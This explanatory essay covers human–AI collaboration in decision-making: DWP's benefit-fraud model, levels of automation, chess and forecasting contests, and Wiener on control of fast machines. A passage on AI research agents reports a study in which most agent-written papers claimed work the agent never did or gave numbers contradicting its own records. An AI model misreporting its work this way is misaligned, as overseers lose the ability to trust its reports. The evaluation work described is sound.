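# Human–AI collaboration in decision-making, and whether human judgement can keep pace with fast machines

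## What does it mean for a person and a machine to share a decision?

Human–AI collaboration in decision-making means that a person and a computer system each contribute something to the same decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious spot, or a loan officer looks at a credit score before lending. Since at least the early 1950s, psychologists and engineers have asked how to divide the jobs in a cockpit or a control room between the operator and the equipment. Computers mostly did calculations then. Now they also make predictions, and some act as AI agents, which use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without instruction at each step. Lawmakers, employers and the public still expect people to set the aims and to answer for what happens.

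"Sharing" is a loose word for this, because a decision has several parts and people and machines can divide them in quite different ways.

### One decision and its parts

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance. Some requests are fraudulent, so DWP has to decide which ones to investigate before it pays. It once required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment first. It now uses a machine-learning model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from past cases. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025) describes the system.

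The work starts with gathering information. Claimants supply the facts, and the computer system passes them to the model in real time. If a request looks risky, an employee reviews any other relevant information available.

The next step is prediction, in which the model estimates the probability that the advance is fraudulent. An employee can make the same sort of estimate, but more slowly. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as picking requests at random. The model's estimate still depends on human judgement, because the model learns from the outcomes of earlier cases. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the result of each human review going back into the algorithm, so the "fraud" label in the data largely reflects what staff concluded.

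Weighing outcomes is different from predicting them. Suppose that a hundred requests each have a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Holding them all back would stop about ten frauds and delay about ninety honest people who are short of money, typically by a day on DWP's figures. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, or roughly £570 each, so stopping ten frauds would save about £5,700. Nobody can tell from the probability alone whether that saving justifies the delay. Somebody has to set a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which the office acts. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the model as flagging claimants whose score is above such a threshold. Setting the threshold takes normative judgement, which means deciding what matters, how much, and what ought to be done.

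In DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), officials found that the model referred some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, although those referrals were less often correct. They judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running and retrain it. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, calls the same model "riddled with algorithmic bias" in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. Better statistics would narrow the factual part of this disagreement, but they would not settle how much extra suspicion an honest claimant should put up with for the sake of public money.

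An employee then approves or declines each request that the model refers, without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent it. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so that employees can't treat a referral as a sign of guilt. DWP says there is "no automated decision making by the model". That seems right for refusals, but in the same document it compares the referred requests with others that are "approved automatically", so at least some decisions to pay involve no person.

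Once a person or a machine has made the decision, a computer can carry it out by releasing or withholding the money. Responsibility for the result is the hardest part to hand over. A claimant can appeal, and the appeal has to reach a person or an institution with the power to change the outcome and take the blame for it. A machine can keep the records. The arrangement is still awkward, because the employee answers for the refusal even though the model has already selected which claimants the employee would look at.

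### Names for the arrangements

Four terms cover most ways of dividing these parts. Under decision support, a machine gives a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the decision. For example, an officer might read "72 per cent likely to be fraudulent" on a screen and then make up her own mind. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The system might draft refusals, but no refusal takes effect until the officer signs it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The system might stop payments, which a supervisor can then release. Under full automation, nobody looks at individual cases, though people still built the system and chose its rules.

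The terms overlap, since an officer who decides with a machine's advice is also in the loop. Usage also varies, and machine-learning engineers often use "human in the loop" to mean people who label training data. The benefits office uses something closer to deferral, a rule that sends some cases to the machine and others to a person, and none of the four terms fits it neatly.

Whether any such arrangement is worth having depends on the comparison one makes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI's help 69 per cent. That is augmentation: the person with the machine did better than the person alone, by 14 points. It is not synergy, which requires the pair to beat both the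 person alone and the machine alone, and here the pair fell four points short of the machine. The same researchers ran the same design with photographs of birds. People alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90, which is synergy. (Formal papers often call this complementarity.)

Whether the hotel result looks like a success or a failure depends on which number the 69 is compared with. An organisation that cannot let a machine decide alone, for legal or ethical reasons, has good reason to care about augmentation. One that is free to choose should look for synergy, because without it the better of the two working alone would have done at least as well on whatever the study measured. On average, experiments find augmentation without synergy, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found this again for generative AI.

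### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

Early researchers tried to divide the work in advance by asking what people and machines are each good at. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council, which included eleven statements comparing the two. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint and defend these statements in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

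| People appeared to surpass the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 appeared to surpass people at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
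| storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including computation |
| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list implies automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to the operator. Some of its entries have aged worse than others. It puts inductive reasoning, which means going from past cases to a general pattern, on the human side, but the benefits model does this too. Long-term storage has also moved from the human side to the machine side. Fitts and his co-authors partly expected such changes; they wrote of "present-day machines" and cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. The "judgement" entry still causes trouble because the word covers both estimating whether a claim is fraudulent, where machines have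 made great progress, and deciding how much a wrongful delay matters.

Critics have objected to the list's approach as well as its entries. Jordan argued in 1963 that once engineers describe a person in the same terms as a machine, they will always find a reason to replace the person. Dekker and Woods complained in 2002 that handing a task to a computer changes the rest of the job. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the effort had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou reply that the list is simple, fits how industries have in fact automated, and came in a report that already warned of operators losing their skills and struggling to take over from a failed machine. That is a fair defence of the list as a description, but it remains weak as a design method because it doesn't account for the change Dekker and Woods describe. In the benefits office, staff who once met every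 claimant now review a selected few, which is a different kind of work.

The 1951 report also sketched several mixtures of human and machine control, from fully automatic operation to human control with machine assistance. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, drew such mixtures out into a scale of ten levels. In the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made standard in 2000, it runs roughly as follows:

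1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
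10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Levels 2 to 4 are decision support, level 5 puts a human in the loop, and level 6 puts one on the loop, as does level 7 if the person can still undo the action. The rest are full automation, with varying amounts of reporting. The step from 5 to 6 is probably the most consequential on the scale, though it looks small, because it changes a busy officer's failure to respond from a refusal into consent.

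A single scale also hides differences between the stages of a decision, so Parasuraman and his co-authors distinguished four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. On this view, the benefits office has no single level of automation. The model does the first analysis by itself, and an employee then analyses the referred requests afresh, without seeing the model's score. Selection is automatic for some requests and human for others. The six-part breakdown is more useful here because the four stages have no separate place for weighing outcomes or answering for the result.

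### Licklider's partnership

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, wanted a closer partnership between people and computers than a division of tasks. He took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) from biology, where two unlike organisms may depend on each other, as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it do. He contrasted this partnership with the large automated systems of his day, in which the operators mostly did what the engineers had failed to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped".

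Licklider drew his evidence from the spring and summer of 1957, when he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating, and plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understood speech over noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the results comparable, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to notice that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

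The 85 per cent figure comes from Licklider's observation of himself, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate. If the figure is accurate, a machine that did all of this preparation instantly would make the same work go a little under seven times as fast, because the remaining 15 per cent would still take as long as before. Human thought would then be the slowest part of the process, and any further gain would have to come from reducing the time the person spends on it.

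In Licklider's division of the work, people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria, evaluate the results and deal with very improbable situations. Machines would do the routine work of turning hypotheses into models, testing them against data, running simulations and drawing graphs. They would also offer elementary evaluations of a course of action where there was enough basis for formal statistics, but would take "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. That last assignment has dated most; the benefits office, for example, bought its model mainly for pattern-matching. Most organisations still say that people set the goals and criteria when they use such tools.

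In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together in real time, because a commander who had to wait a week for a program to run would have lost the battle. He saw the computer's speed mostly as a problem of cost. Computers were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many users should share them. The same year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a worse problem, that a machine might act before people could correct it.

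Licklider did not think the arrangement would last for ever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded that in the distant future thinking would belong to machines alone. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He took that to leave five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500".

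How long such an interim lasts depends on three questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether the officer or the model is more accurate, which can be measured by counting right and wrong answers. The second is who is fast enough. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 1.4 million advances would take 350,000 hours of staff time a year, so an office whose staff judged fraud better than the model might still lack the review capacity, the number of machine decisions that people can properly examine in a given time. The third is whose values count, the department's, the taxpayer's or the claimant's, and answering the first two questions does not settle it. A more accurate model would keep fewer honest people waiting for their money, but the office would still have to decide how many such delays are acceptable.

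## Can people still compete with fast computers at making decisions?

Researchers have compared the accuracy of people and machines for decades. Machines clearly beat people at chess, and they match or beat people at most predictions based on recorded facts. People are about as good as the best machines at forecasting world events. They still seem to be better at open-ended research, though the evidence is thin.

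### How speed becomes quality

A fast computer makes better decisions than a slow one only if it can use the extra speed to improve the answer, for example by searching more options. An average chess position allows about 35 legal moves, and each of those allows about 35 replies, so looking n single moves ahead means examining roughly 35^n positions. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) reports that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million possibilities a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Since 35^7 is about 64 billion, a machine that tried every move could not finish searching seven single moves ahead in that time.

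Once a chess program finds one reply that ruins a move, it can skip the other replies to that move and search deeper elsewhere. If it happens to look at the best moves first, this cuts the number of positions to roughly the square root, which about doubles the depth it can reach. Even so, doubling the program's speed adds only about a fifth of a move to its search depth (log 2 / log 35), or perhaps two-fifths with ideal skipping. The program also has to score the positions where its search stops. If it scores them badly, it can search deeply and still choose a bad move.

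A computer can also make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system that is right only 5 per cent of the time therefore has about a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer in fifty attempts. This is useful only to someone who can tell which answers are right, because picking one at random leaves the success rate at 5 per cent. If a check passes every right answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones, only about a third of the answers that pass are right, and making more attempts does not raise that share.

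Speed helps most where answers can be checked easily and reliably. Mathematics is a good example, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In *AI #196*, the commentator Zvi reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If the report is right, nobody had to read 17.4 million lines to learn whether they were correct, though somebody did have to check that the formal statement matched the conjecture.

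Nobody can check a forecast until the event happens, so people who build forecasting programs tend to average several attempts instead of choosing one. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, covers a contest between such programs in autumn 2025. Of the winners, 86 per cent combined several forecasts, and on average the winners queried a language model about 28 times per question, against 7 for the rest. This may not be why they won, since they may have been more careful in general. Averaging cancels errors that differ between attempts but leaves any error they all share.

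### Chess, against the machine and with it

Computers overtook ordinary chess players long before they overtook the world champion. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins's review of Kasparov's later book, reports his estimate that by 1977 machines were better than all but the top 5 per cent of people. In 1985 Kasparov could still beat 32 computers at once in Hamburg. He narrowly beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, but IBM then doubled the machine's processing power, and he lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

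Kasparov was unimpressed by the way Deep Blue played. Researchers had once hoped for a program with something like human intuition, but Deep Blue won by calculating. The method hardly matters, though, to someone choosing a chess adviser. In 2003 Kasparov could only tie two matches against programs running on ordinary commercial servers, and by 2010 a $50 program for a home computer would easily beat most grandmasters, the holders of the game's highest title.

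Kasparov had also tried playing with a computer instead of against one. In León in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer during their games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games can't prove much, but his explanation is plausible because giving both players the same tool removes differences in whatever skill it replaces.

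In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, in which people could enter as teams and use any computers they liked. Several grandmasters entered, with several machines each. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the tournament using three computers at once. According to Kasparov, their skill at directing the machines to look very deeply into particular positions outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other teams' stronger hardware. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a machine and a worse process.

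People have relied heavily on that sentence, but it describes one tournament, and nobody tested the process separately, for example by having the grandmasters use the amateurs' working method. An entry running Hydra won the next tournament in the same series. Kasparov's general point, that working with a machine is a separate ability, has better support. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) studied tournaments played by humans, by chess programs and by the two together. It found that skill at playing with a chess program was unrelated or even negatively related to skill at ordinary chess. This result doesn't show that the ability still adds anything once the program is strong enough.

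Later evidence suggests that a person adds little to a chess engine. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written admiringly about teams of people and engines, and other observers found it hard to see any major advantage over engines alone. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine finished first and the best team with a person in it came third. Kasparov expressed confidence that same year that a team with a suitable operator would still win. The tournament result counts against his view, but a single tournament is weak evidence, as was the 2005 event that encouraged optimism about the teams. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so any contribution a person still makes rarely affects the score.

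Chess ratings give a rough idea of how far the best engines are ahead of people. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, and engine rating lists put the best engines at around 3600. A player rated 700 points lower can expect fewer than two points from a hundred games, although the two scales don't line up exactly because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. To improve on the engine's play, a partner that much weaker has to recognise the rare position in which the engine is wrong and accept its moves the rest of the time.

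### Simple formulas against experts

Most decisions lack the fixed rules and agreed winner of chess, but much professional work involves predicting something definite from a file, such as whether a patient will relapse or a student will pass. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts who read the file and formed an impression with clerks who put the recorded facts through a fixed formula. He found about twenty studies that had tried both, and in all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

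William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis that pooled 136 comparisons from many studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. The experts did substantially better in 8 of them. The other 128 split almost evenly between clear wins for the formula and rough ties. On average, the formula was about 10 per cent more accurate. It kept its advantage over more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

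The average gap between experts and formulas is modest, and experts matched the formula in nearly half the studies. But a formula takes almost no time or money to apply, so equal accuracy is often reason enough to use one. In most of the eight studies where experts did better, they had information that the formula lacked, so those results are weak evidence that experts combined the same facts better.

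The advantage of these formulas was consistency rather than speed, since a clerk with a pencil could apply most of them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed how much consistency helps. In one example, 80 people at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Formulas that copied the weight each person usually gave to each fact reached 0.50. A formula that put the ten facts on a common scale and added them up with equal weights reached 0.60.

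A copy of a judge can beat the judge because it always gives the same answer to the same file. A person who reads a file twice may give two different answers, perhaps because of tiredness or because the previous file was unusually good. If a judge's departures from his usual weights contain no useful information, his correlation with the truth is the copy's correlation multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which measures how closely he keeps to those weights. In the Illinois example that number would be about two-thirds. Equal weights do well because people usually know which facts matter and in which direction, though they are much worse at adding the facts up.

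Meehl also supplied the best-known case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to have affected the data, so the person who knows about this one should ignore the prediction.

People see too many exceptions like the broken leg. If a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 cases out of 100, reversing one of its answers at random makes things worse nine times out of ten. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling the formula helps only when it is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks out, although it is wrong in just a tenth of cases overall. An actual broken leg easily meets that standard, but a feeling that an applicant is somehow different usually doesn't,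 and the person with the feeling may be unable to tell which situation he is in.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Chess players and experienced nurses can meet both conditions, but people who pick individual shares or predict politics years ahead mostly can't, however long they have been doing it. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

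Regular cues and quick feedback separate real expertise from the illusion of it, but they don't ensure that an expert can outperform a machine. A learning program needs them too, and chess has plenty of both. Where the cues are weak but real, a formula can use them more consistently than a person can. People may still have an advantage in the rare case where the decisive fact is not in the data.

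### Forecasting world events

Forecasting world events used to seem made up of rare cases, because each question is new and the forecaster first has to find out which facts matter. Meehl's formula could not discover a broken leg, but a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text, can read the news. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the company Preseen describes how its agent monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel and read election results in Amharic for one about Ethiopia. He estimates that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week.

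Contests score these forecasts by comparing the stated probability with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confidence helps a forecaster only when it is justified.

Over two years, Metaculus has run a series of contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots (automated forecasters). The contests use a different score, in which zero means a tie and a negative number means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

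| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The last gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that the teams are equal, since each season has a limited number of questions (Metaculus scored 297 for the bots in spring 2026). In the summer ranking of individual people and bots, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

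Wilson also reports that when Metaculus enlarged the bot team from the ten best bots to all 274, its score fell from −0.26 to −12.08. Adding weak forecasters to an average can hurt accuracy more than the larger number helps, so a team still needs some way of choosing whom to include.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A year earlier, Metaculus's own bot came 37th out of 551, but it was fairly simple, so the comparison exaggerates the progress. Jeffrey Liang of Texas estimates that he built the winner in under 150 hours, and he spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. The contest's entrants are not necessarily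 the world's best forecasters, and its questions reach only about four months ahead.

ForecastBench, a separate and more debated benchmark, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that superforecasters still led in every category on the scale introduced in March 2026. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters.

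Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so machines that keep improving are being compared with people's performance from two years ago. The company has an obvious interest, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that its statistical link to the 2024 scores grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

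Dominus (2026) raised a different problem in *The copier line*. Entrants could score well on some ForecastBench questions by copying a market price. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability, and entrants see that price. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 2026, none reliably beat the price after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though the superforecasters' median forecast and the leading AI system both came close. So there is no clear evidence that the best people or the best machines add information beyond the market price on these questions.

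Even if people forecast as accurately as machines, they are slower and more expensive. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organisation that could once afford only a few good forecasts a year can now get one before almost any decision and request an update the next morning.

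### Long tasks and open-ended research

Many decisions, unlike a single forecast, are part of long pieces of work in which one early mistake can spoil everything after it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before an AI agent's success rate falls to 50 per cent, or to 80 per cent. It calls these lengths time horizons, and measures them by how long skilled people take to do the tasks, which are mostly in software. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, its first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Between the two models, the 50 per cent horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80 per cent horizon did not quite double.

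These estimates have wide margins of error, and newer models manage longer tasks. METR found that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons had grown at about the same rate over several years. The size of the gap between them still matters when deciding which tasks to hand over. If a reliable test can catch every failure, a 50 per cent success rate is enough, because seven independent attempts would produce at least one success more than 99 per cent of the time. If nobody can check the result, the agent needs to be right first time, so the 80 per cent horizon, or a stricter one, is a better guide.

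Research is hard to check in this sense, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers, one question per agent. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate funds for computing. The team asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission.

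The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer prose. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

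The agents mostly failed at choosing what to do next. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats to their claims when they should have started again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Extra speed could not help them much, because they did not use the criticism to choose a better direction.

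The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. The comparison also favours people, since the original authors had worked on their questions for months and nobody gave a human team the same six days the AI had. Kirgis and colleagues did repeat one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures.

A larger test in October 2026 had a similar result in other sciences. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished direction for follow-up work and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because the paper claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Kirgis and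 colleagues had looked for such misrepresentation in their runs and found no significant case, so its frequency may depend heavily on the model and the set-up. Anyone who hands research to an agent still needs a person who can tell whether the paper is really finished or only looks finished.

### Which human advantages are left

People's clearest recently measured advantage is their judgement in open-ended research. The very best forecasters may have another, but the evidence is only four people at the top of one season's table. There is also some evidence about conditional forecasts, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, for example what cutting a police budget would do to crime. These forecasts matter for decisions because anyone choosing between policies needs to know what each would cause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting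 Research Institute tested them in about late 2025 and found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought that machines still trailed superforecasters a year later, but they had not yet tested this.

Other claims rest on opinion. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that people still have an edge on questions that run for years. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check, and the evidence that people are good at such questions is thin too. The forecaster in Telling the Future thinks that language models lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living in the world, but he now believes this knowledge matters less than he used to think, because people often rely on judgement when a proper analysis would take too long, and a machine can do the analysis. People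 can still telephone a witness or visit a factory, which is a real advantage, but it comes from access to information and shrinks whenever someone writes up what they learned for a machine to read.

Measured human advantages have not lasted long, and the recent ones have shrunk faster. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue twelve years after his 32 wins in Hamburg, and an engine finished ahead of every mixed team in a tournament twelve years after the amateurs' freestyle victory. The professional forecasters' lead fell from 20 points to about one in less than a year. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its professionals by mid-2027, and by summer 2026 the bot team was within a third of a point.

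Both people and machines are bad at forecasting how long the lead in research will last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts attribute these misses to one long run of correlated bad luck. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often things happened in the past, works poorly for a technology that keeps doing things for the first time.

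## What can people control when machines act faster than they can?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people can lose control of a machine that acts faster than they can understand it. Many people at the time assumed this couldn't happen, because people had built the machine and could step in whenever they liked. Wiener accepted that people can probably work out eventually why a machine did what it did, but it may finish its task long before then, making their criticism too late to matter. His simplest example was a driver who sees a wall but can't react before the car hits it. At motorway speed, a car covers about 30 metres in one second.

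Wiener described human action as feedback, in which people act, see what happens and correct themselves. An off switch gives people the power to change a machine's course, but to control the machine they also need the information to know when to use that power. He compared people who lack this information to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they don't feel where their limbs are.

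A machine can act too fast for people to control even if it is slow by a computer's standards. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running at maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. The harm is roughly the rate at which the machine does damage multiplied by the time people take to notice, understand and stop it. A trading program can lose as much money in minutes as the factory loses in months.

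Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody can interfere, "we had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want. He pointed to stories in which magic grants wishes literally, including one in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Whether an action can be undone matters as much as its speed. A bank can reverse a mistaken payment made in a millisecond, but an army can't take back a missile that has hit an aircraft.

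### How slow is a person?

For the human side of Wiener's comparison, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people think, perceive and act at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Their first example is an expert typist who copies a text at 120 words a minute, which is ten letters a second if a word has five letters. Each letter carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess what comes next. The typist therefore handles about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they type random letters, which suggests that they depend on this predictability.

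Finger speed doesn't seem to be the main thing that slows people down. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, a player studies the cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 11.8 bits a second. Zheng and Meister collected other estimates of such rates from laboratory experiments and competitions.

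| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Choosing between responses in a laboratory | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the computer game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

The highest figures are about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is an order of magnitude, not a measured constant. The rate also depends on what researchers count. For speech, *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second if they count sounds and about 13 if they count words, and adds that the rate is unlikely to stay constant during real conversation. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the 10-bit figure includes only what changes the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist hits but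 not how hard. Zheng and Meister therefore need tasks with a clear criterion of success and leave out activities such as dancing.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. He said including them would give a "vastly higher" rate, but he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing.

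Even with these objections, people remain far slower than computers. The bigger problem is that bits per second do not measure how quickly people make good decisions. A verdict of guilty or not guilty carries at most one bit, yet a jury may need a week to reach it. The rate is more useful as a limit on how much evidence a person can take in before deciding. At the reading speeds in the table, and assuming five bits a word, a person can read roughly 2,000 to 3,200 words in six minutes, so a reviewer with that long for a 10,000-word file has to skip most of it.

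People also think about one thing at a time, which matters if they have to watch several machines. Meister told Scientific American that the reason is "a deep mystery". He and Zheng expect engineers eventually to redesign roads for machines that process thousands of bits a second, and think people should then stay off them, as snails should stay off motorways. They base this partly on the claim that growing computing power will let machines excel at every human task. That claim goes too far, since extra speed doesn't always produce better answers, but people could still be too slow for such roads even if their judgement were no worse than the machines'.

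### When the action is over before anyone can respond

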